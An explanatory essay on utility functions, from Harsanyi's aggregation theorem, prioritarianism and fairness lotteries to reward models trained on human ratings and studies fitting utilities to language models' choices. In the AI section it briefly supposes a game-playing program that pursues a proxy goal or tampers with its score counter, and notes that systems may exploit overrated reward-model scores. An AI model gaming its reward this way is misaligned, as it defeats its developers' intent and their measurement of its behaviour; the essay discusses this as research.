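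The table also suggests a reason to reject the third assumption. Under the first lottery, Gita and Hugo always get the same result, while under the second, one or the other always ends up with nothing. Someone who values equal results could prefer the first, even though each person has the same chances in both. Greaves mentions another objection, from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that people's tastes deserve more deference than their beliefs about facts. If Gita and Hugo want to bet their savings against each other because each expects to win, an observer has little reason to approve.

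### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Utilitarians add up amounts of goodness, and Harsanyi's observer adds up expected utilities. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem doesn't show that the two quantities are the same. Suppose we can measure in units how good Gita's and Hugo's lives are, and that each, like Ella, has a utility equal to the square root of the number of units. The observer gives them equal weight.

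| Policy | Units for Gita | Units for Hugo | Sum of units | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Second | 49 | 49 | 98 | 14 |

A utilitarian who adds the units chooses the first policy, while Harsanyi's observer chooses the second.

If the units measure goodness, the observer is a prioritarian, someone who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to a person who is worse off. For her, raising Hugo from 0 to 49 counts for 7, while raising Gita from 49 to 100 counts for 3. The legal scholar Matthew Adler favours a family of formulas that includes this one.

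*Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) criticizes Adler's formulas because their rankings can depend on where we set zero. Take a formula that adds the square roots of people's utilities. Suppose two people have equally miserable lives, and we can give each of them one unit or give one of them three. If we count their present level as 0, the square roots total 2 for sharing and about 1.7 for giving three units to one person, so sharing is better. If we count their present level as 100, sharing gives 101 each, for a total of about 20.10, and giving three units to one person gives 100 and 103, for about 20.15. Sharing is now worse, although nothing about the two lives has changed. Ordinary sums avoid this problem, because raising everyone's number by 100 in both outcomes leaves the difference between the totals the same.

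Greaves quotes the exchange that followed. Sen granted that the observer's von Neumann–Morgenstern values must be a linear combination of everyone else's, but saw no obligation to use those values whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that someone who chooses policies by adding up people's expected-utility functions, but refuses to call them measures of welfare, is just disguising her utilitarianism. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she also thinks Sen's question may not have a definite answer.

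### Can utility fix the scale of goodness?

Broome's reply builds on his argument about Ella, that one improvement is larger than another if it counts for more. Ella's gambles show only how improvements compare within her own life. If Harsanyi's assumptions hold, the same numbers also determine how improvements compare between people. For Gita and Hugo, the step from 0 to 49 units counts for more than the step from 49 to 100, both when one of them gambles and when the observer chooses between them. It's then hard to see how the units measure anything that matters to either decision. We could conclude that the real amounts of goodness are 0, 7 and 10, and that the observer was adding up goodness.

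Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She thinks "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory, so he was entitled to pick one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar point by comparing utility with temperature, which was just an ordering from colder to hotter until thermometry gave it a scale.

An opponent needs another scale that doesn't depend on lotteries. One candidate counts the smallest differences in happiness that a person can notice. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, and Ng uses it to compare utility between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Greaves objects that the number of noticeable steps could be far larger between two very happy states than between two unhappy ones, even if the two changes seem equally large. She thinks the expected-utility scale fits ordinary talk about well-being better,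 because we build that scale from judgements about how much each change matters.

In a later paper, Weymark accepted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he denied that it gives a compelling ethical reason to measure welfare this way.

I think Greaves is right that much of this dispute is about a word, since the observer chooses 49 units each whatever we call her numbers. But part of it is about what to do. If lotteries were better for Gita and Hugo whenever they gave more units on average, the same observer would choose the first policy, which gives Gita 100 units and Hugo none. Someone who thinks we should still share equally, whichever of them stood to get the 100, has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

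The conflict is clearest for a prioritarian who accepts expected utility as the measure of well-being. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, distinguishes this view from one that gives priority according to an amount of well-being defined independently of utility. Suppose Gita can have a utility of 5 for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 11, and nobody else is affected. The flip is better for her, since it averages 5.5. But a prioritarian who takes square roots of utilities before averaging scores the certain option at about 2.2 and the flip at about 1.7. This prioritarian would choose the certain option, even though it is worse for Gita and helps nobody else.

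### Whose utility counts for how much?

Even if expected utility measures each person's good, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Suppose the observer counts Gita's utility three times and Hugo's once. The first policy now scores 3 × 10 + 0 = 30 and the second 3 × 7 + 7 = 28, so she chooses the first and gives Gita everything. She still meets all three of Harsanyi's assumptions. Weymark therefore calls Harsanyi's results "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

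We can't fix this just by requiring equal weights. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so equal weights mean nothing until we know when a unit for Gita is the same amount of good as a unit for Hugo.

Harsanyi had another argument, first published in 1953, that gives everyone equal weight. He imagined an observer choosing between policies as if she had an equal chance of being each person affected. If she maximises expected utility, she adds up everyone's utilities with equal weight, since each is multiplied by the same probability. (John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue that she would choose the policy that is best for the worst-off person.) But to make the choice, she has to compare being Gita with a course to being Hugo with a trip, which is the comparison we wanted to explain.

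Philosophers call preferences of this kind "extended preferences", because they also cover whose life and tastes one would have. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) find the idea more coherent than many critics do, but doubt that it helps people who define well-being as getting what one prefers.

It's also unclear what adding two people's well-being means. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, looks for a similar operation for well-being, such as imagining two lives lived one after the other.

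Many decisions need only a rough comparison. As Greaves points out, we readily say that $100 usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. In our example, the observer prefers the first policy only if she gives Gita more than 7/3 times Hugo's weight. Anyone confident that the right ratio is below 2.3 can choose the second policy without knowing the exact ratio. The theorem also assumes that the same people exist whatever we do, so we can't use it to decide whether to create more people.

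### Tossing a coin for a kidney

Suppose Gita and Hugo both need a kidney transplant and the hospital has one kidney. They have equal claims, so the observer is indifferent about who gets it. By independence, she must also be indifferent between giving it to Gita and tossing a coin, because either way one person gets it and the other doesn't. In a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Peter Diamond (1967) objected that tossing the coin is better because it gives Hugo a fair chance.

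Many people agree with Diamond. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots. A lottery also leaves less room for prejudice and bribery, but Diamond's point applies even if the hospital is free of both.

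One response is to drop independence for the observer. Epstein and Segal do this but keep it for individuals. Suppose the observer is indifferent between two lotteries, and some people would do better under the first while others would do better under the second. Epstein and Segal require her to prefer a fair coin toss between the lotteries to either one. From this and a few other conditions, they prove that she must rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

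The simplest example is to multiply the two people's expected utilities. If getting the kidney has a utility of 2 and going without has a utility of 1, giving it to Gita scores 2 × 1 = 2. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 1.5, so it scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

Harsanyi's defenders can ask why the observer doesn't toss again once the coin has favoured Gita. Epstein and Segal answer, as we did for the parent who tossed a coin for the car, that Hugo has already had his fair chance. Judged from the start, a plan to toss again whenever Gita wins would give her only a 25 percent chance of the kidney and would score 1.25 × 1.75, or about 2.19. A single toss scores 2.25, so the observer should stick to the first result.

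Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the biological lottery that gives people their genes. Few of us would want the government to reshuffle genes at random. Epstein and Segal reply that if nature has already given people fair chances, another lottery may add nothing.

The other response keeps independence and counts fairness as part of the outcome. The observer might give 10 points to "Gita gets the kidney after a fair toss" and 9 to "Gita gets the kidney without one", with the same numbers for Hugo. The toss then scores 10 on average, and choosing a patient without a toss scores 9. Broome's rule allows us to treat these outcomes as different, since fairness is a good reason to prefer one to the other.

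But the VNM axioms also require the observer to rank a lottery in which Gita is certain to get the kidney after a fair toss. No such lottery can exist, because Hugo could have won a fair toss.

Counting fairness this way can also conflict with Harsanyi's third assumption. Suppose a biased official will choose between the patients, and neither knows whom he favours, so each thinks they have an even chance, as they would with a coin. If unfairness isn't bad for either patient, both are indifferent between the official and the coin, yet the observer prefers the coin. We can avoid the conflict by saying, as Broome does, that unfair treatment is bad for the person who suffers it. The observer can then still add up people's utilities, but those utilities depend on how the hospital treated people as well as on who got the kidney.

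### Can we rewrite duties as something to maximise?

Some moral theories judge acts directly. Under such a theory, for example, Irene might have a duty not to kill an innocent person, even to save five others, or the victim might have a right not to be killed. Philosophers "consequentialise" the theory by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the right act is always the one whose outcome has the highest number. The numbers have to depend on different things in different cases.

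| What Irene could prevent by killing one person | What the numbers must penalise to forbid it |
|---|---|
| Five deaths from disease | Killings, much more than other deaths |
| Five killings by other people | Killings by Irene |
| Five killings that she would otherwise commit later | A killing by Irene now |

A penalty on killings in general works only in the first row. In the second, it would require Irene to kill one person, because one killing is penalised less than five. We have to penalise killings by Irene in particular, and we need a different function for her brother, who has his own duty not to kill. Both functions can be consistent, but they can't both measure how good the world is overall, because they rank the same outcomes differently. The third row also requires a different function at each moment.

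Theories with rules like Irene's can be rewritten this way if each person may have her own utility function, but not if everybody must share one ranking of outcomes. In 2011 the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that consequentialism requires a shared ranking.

Even then, moral dilemmas don't fit the rule of maximising. Suppose Irene has promised to be in two places at noon, and under some theory breaking either promise is wrong. If she has only two options, at least one of them must have the highest number, so it is right under the rule. We could instead call any act wrong if it scores below some threshold, but then her best option may still be wrong, so maximising would no longer be enough to make an act right.

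Permissions to do less than the best are also hard to fit to a utility function. Suppose Jonas can keep his $5,000 or use it to save lives. Many people think he may keep it. They also think that if he gives it away, he shouldn't save one person when he could save two for the same price.

| Jonas's options | What he may do |
|---|---|
| Keep the money or save one person | Either |
| Keep the money or save two people | Either |
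| Save one person or save two, at the same cost | Save two |

If the right acts are those with the highest number, keeping the money must have the same number as saving one person (first row) and the same number as saving two (second row). Saving one and saving two must therefore tie, which contradicts the third row. Farah's preferences had the same structure, and two functions help here too. Jonas may choose any option unless another one costs him no more and saves more people. (A full theory would also have to limit how small a cost can excuse him.) A single function could fit if we treated "saving one when he could have saved two" and "saving one when he couldn't" as different options, but its numbers would then depend on what else he could have done.

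We can also test a utility function on choices that involve probabilities. Suppose a court has a duty not to punish innocent people, and we assign a utility of −1,000 to punishing an innocent person, 1 to punishing a guilty shoplifter, 100 to punishing a guilty murderer and 0 to letting anyone go. If the court maximises expected utility, it convicts a suspected shoplifter only when the chance that he is innocent is below about one in 1,000, but it convicts a murder suspect whenever that chance is below one in 11. A theory that requires the same standard of proof for both crimes doesn't fit these numbers. It would fit if we changed −1,000 to −100,000 in murder cases, but that would be a new claim about how bad such mistakes are.

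When the rewriting works, it shows that the theory's verdicts have a certain structure, but not that people should obey the theory because the outcomes are better. One person may refuse to kill because she thinks a killing makes the world worse, and another because she thinks the victim has a right to live, yet the same function can fit both. If we chose the function's numbers by looking up the theory's verdict on each act, it explains no more than the one that gave 1 to whatever Anna did and 0 to everything else. We learn more if the function also gives the right answer in new cases, because this shows that a few features of outcomes are enough to predict what the theory requires.

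## What does "utility function" mean in AI research, and what have the tests found?

AI researchers sometimes fit a utility function to choices a machine has already made. Philosophers who turn duties into something to maximise work the same way, starting with verdicts and looking for numbers that fit them. But AI researchers also use the term for numbers that come before the choices, which a programmer writes into a program or engineers use to train a system.

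### Written, trained and fitted

In the simplest case, the program itself contains the function. A route planner might score each route by how few minutes it takes, then pick the route with the highest score. We can find out what the planner maximises by reading its code.

During training, a reward function scores the results of the system's actions, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished system needn't contain the reward function, and it usually keeps working after engineers switch the scoring off.

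Researchers can also test a finished system by offering it pairs of options and looking for numbers that reproduce its choices, much as we found Clara's utilities from her answers about tickets.

For a single system, the reward function and the fitted function can differ, because programs with different aims can all earn high reward in training. Suppose engineers train a program to play a video game, giving it a point for each coin it reaches, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. A program that heads for the coin and one that just runs to the right will behave identically and earn every point, so training can't favour either. If the engineers then put the coin in the middle of a new level, the second program may run straight past it. They rewarded coins, but a function fitted to this program's behaviour would give points for reaching the right-hand end. A third program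 might aim at the score itself, and would behave like the other two until it found a way to tamper with the counter.

Language models also seem to have tastes in the work they do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, and made them do the one they picked. The models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative jobs of similar length, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models. Training doesn't obviously explain this taste, because developers train these models to be helpful assistants, and users often want help with tedious work. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the same models before that training, so they can't tell whether the taste comes from the text the models learned from or is a side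 effect of the rewards used to make them assistants.

A program that learns what people want can also confuse reward with value. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A program inferring her reward function might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, when she only wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function can record how highly Miriam values being vaccinated, but not why. This is a good objection to a plain list of scores, but a model could give utility only to staying well and treat the vaccine as a way to improve the odds of that. It would then correctly predict that she wouldn't get a vaccine that didn't work.

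### One score for each answer

Nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good, so chatbot developers often build the reward function from people's judgments. They show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second network, called a reward model, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

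The usual reward model assumes that people choose in the way described by the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a single score r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 percent, and a lead of three points to 95 percent. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The model can then score answers that nobody has rated.

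Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, as with an expected-utility function. But the differences between these scores describe how reliably raters choose one answer over another, whereas Clara's utilities describe how she gambles. If 95 percent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the gap is about three points. If 73 percent prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice that sounds expert, the gap is only one point, although far more is at stake.

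The model can be wrong about people, because the rates at which they choose A over B and B over C determine the rate at which it allows them to choose A over C. If raters choose A over B 80 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 75 percent of the time (3 to 1), then under the model the odds of choosing A over C must be 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. If the true figure is 60 percent, no set of scores fits all three rates.

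Developers will still get scores from such data, but the scores depend on which pairs they collected. If raters compared only A with B and A with C, the best-fitting scores put C above B, even though raters would choose B over C three times out of four. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

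Even when the model fits, small errors can greatly change its predictions if raters are nearly unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which raters choose A over C 99 percent of the time and C over B 2 percent of the time. The formula then implies that they choose A over B 67 percent of the time. But if a reward model learns 99.99 percent for A over C instead of 99, it predicts over 99 percent for A over B, and if it learns 98.01 percent, it predicts an even split.

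### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose half of the raters like short answers and the other half like long ones, and each rater picks the kind they like 90 percent of the time.

| Raters | How often they choose the short answer | What the best-fitting scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 90% | 50% |
| Second half | 10% | 50% |
| Everyone together | 50% | 50% |

The best-fitting scores are equal. They match the overall figure exactly but are off by 40 percentage points for every rater. We would get the same scores if nobody cared about length.

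If 60 percent of raters prefer short answers, short answers win 58 percent of comparisons and score about 0.3 points higher. A chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring answer would then give short answers to everyone, including the 40 percent who would nearly always choose a long one.

More comparisons don't solve the problem if the records don't show who made each one. Suppose we add a medium-length answer and consider two possible populations, with rankings listed from best to worst.

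| Population | Ranking of one half | Ranking of the other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | Short, medium, long | Long, medium, short |
| Second | Medium, short, long | Long, short, medium |

In both populations, raters split evenly on every pair. A developer who wants an answer that nobody ranks last should choose the medium one for the first population and the short one for the second, but she can't tell from the comparisons which population she has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof by Qin and colleagues that developers can't identify the different kinds of raters in a mixed group from paired choices, and need rankings of three or more answers.

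### Should ratings stand in for values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the wider approach, which they call "preferentist". They attribute four assumptions to it:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
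- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Programs that infer people's preferences often use a model in which a person's chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities as the scores.

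Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the formula treats every departure from the best choice as random, while people make systematic mistakes. A program that uses it would probably infer the wrong preferences for someone who overweights small chances. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals and planners implies that learning people's mistakes together with their preferences doesn't solve the problem without further assumptions. The formula also doesn't allow for options that people can't rank, such as Farah's two careers.

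Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that a record of preferences omits those reasons and values. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, and letting the people it affects negotiate those standards.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define "values" and relied heavily on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training with human feedback, and looked for others that cited them, so their sample probably overstates how common ratings are in alignment research as a whole.

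Defenders can reply that the method doesn't need a theory of value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that training only requires the reward model to rank pairs correctly. It also acknowledges that reasonable raters may disagree and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the Bradley–Terry model "deliberately minimal" and treats the reward model as a proxy. An engineer can use reward scores without believing that value is a quantity, just as a teacher can mark essays out of 20 without believing that quality is one.

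This is a good defence where raters mostly agree, for example about whether a recipe is easy to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. But a model can "rank pairs correctly" only if a correct ranking exists, and the raters who disagreed about length did not share one. Rough scores are also riskier when a system searches for the highest-scoring answer, because it may find one that the reward model overrates.

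### Does one ranking fit a language model's choices?

Reward models represent human raters' preferences, so they don't show what a language model would choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by fitting utilities to language models' own choices. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

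To allow for inconsistent answers, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the chance that a model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the rising curve that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. They fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and tested them on others. This is a test of an ordinal utility function, with an allowance for noise.

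The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were made by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own. They also fitted curves to choices about saving lives and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

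Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested these results more strictly. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome good or bad and three with more. After checking the variants, they kept 100 sets and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model has a fixed ranking, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it.

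On average, only 59.5 percent of the comparisons between a set and an unrelated outcome passed, although a fitted formula still predicted held-out choices well. Bigger models weren't reliably more consistent, but all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were more consistent when they reasoned before answering.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, the smallest | 25% | 58% |
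| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard | 41% | 59% |

The pass mark is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. A chooser with a fixed ranking who occasionally slipped would sometimes fail too, and most of the curves rose overall. But when Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. So the models could tell which version was better, but didn't always favour it over something else.

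Wang and colleagues tested choices that had consequences and also found fewer cycles in more capable models, which supports Mazeika's claim. But some models tend to pick the option in a particular position, either first or second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend was weaker for questions, and they could no longer distinguish it from chance for workplace tasks.

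### Moral choices and misleading averages

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six sets of stories, from severe to mild, and presented each set in two orders, for a total of 12 sets per model. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated trials.

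| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The more likely answers fit one ranking | 60% |
| They fit one ranking, and each has a probability of at least 90% | 13% |
| The probabilities fit some mixture of rankings | 22% |

No model met any of these requirements in all 12 sets. The most successful, GPT-5.2, met the first requirement in ten sets. This is far better than chance, since choices made by coin toss would almost never fit a ranking of the seven stories in a set.

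A utility function over stories can rank loyalty above fairness in one set and below it in another, because the stories differ, but it can't account for a ranking that changes when the same two stories appear in the opposite order. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. The models answered without reasoning first, and they might do better if they reasoned through the stories.

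Wasson and colleagues also show how averaging can create a ranking that wasn't there. Suppose a model judges violations A, B and C in two sets.

| Judgement | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The more likely answers form a cycle in both sets, but the averages rank A worst, then B, then C. In the experiment, four of the five models fitted a single ranking after averaging. For three of them, that ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders of each question, so their method could hide some inconsistency of this kind.

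### Do the fitted utilities motivate anything?

A utility function can predict which option a model picks without predicting what the model will work to get. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The options were government policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting.

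They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
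|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because appeals for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promised outcomes could also affect quality, since harmful ones made it worse. (Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.)

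This is good evidence against treating the fitted numbers as a general measure of what a model tries to bring about. It doesn't rule out an ordinal utility function over the outcomes. A person can prefer one charity to another and write equally well for both, especially if she doubts that the sponsor exists. The preferences may still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

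### Do language models average utilities?

An expected-utility function must also value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by fitting a utility to each lottery from a model's choices and comparing it with that average. The two were closer in larger models, even when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

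Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used their own questionnaires to test models against the four VNM axioms. Models that reasoned before answering broke the axioms less often. When a model breaks the axioms, we can't always tell which one it broke. For example, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi that someone with incomplete preferences could make the Allais choices without violating independence.

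Tak and colleagues also tested risk-neutrality about money. A typical question offers $5 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Qwen3, a small reasoning model, nearly always took the option with the higher average. But it strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds and the same prize. That fits expected utility only if it thought the unknown odds were worse, and nothing in the question suggested they were. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled.

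By contrast, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models it tested were risk-averse. The models chose between investments, such as one with an average return of 5 percent and a small spread and another with an average of 12 percent and a larger spread. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was worse in every way.

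Buchanan and Foster made the models answer with a single word or letter, while Qwen3 could work out the averages first. That may explain why the results differ, although the questions differed too. Buchanan and Foster also assumed a formula that trades average return against spread, and none of their six checks tests the VNM independence axiom. So they measured how cautious the models were and tested whether the models' rankings were stable, but didn't test whether the models average utilities.

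### Why this isn't evidence about people

A language model that fits a utility function doesn't show that people do too, even though it learned from human writing. The model can be consistent when those people aren't, because averaging two cycles can produce a ranking, as in Wasson's case. Even if every person is consistent, a model that copied the majority view on each pair of options could have preferences that form a cycle, as Anna's majority choices did when her ranking changed with her mood.

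After a model has learned from text, developers also train it in ways that change how it chooses. Training on ratings rewards answers according to a single score, which may make a model's choices fit a single scale better. Buchanan and Foster retrained one model to have the attitude to risk they specified, and its later choices closely matched that target. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training AI systems directly to satisfy GARP and similar conditions. If that works, the resulting consistency will be evidence about the training.

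Models and people also behaved differently in the available comparisons. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and had an average CCEI above 0.997, higher than people's scores in similar tests. The Dutch panel averaged 0.881 in a similar task. Qwen3 was also nearly risk-neutral, while most people are risk-averse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model and the subject, and recommends using them to diagnose a trained system rather than to show that it has a stable utility function.

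The distinction matters in practice because some programs ask a language model to turn a person's description of what she wants into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable utility function in dollars could reproduce such numbers, and reports that it could not. Whether the numbers are consistent doesn't show whether the person's own preferences are. Many of the papers that Smart and colleagues read use language models in place of human raters. Such ratings can't show whether people would have agreed with them, or with each other.
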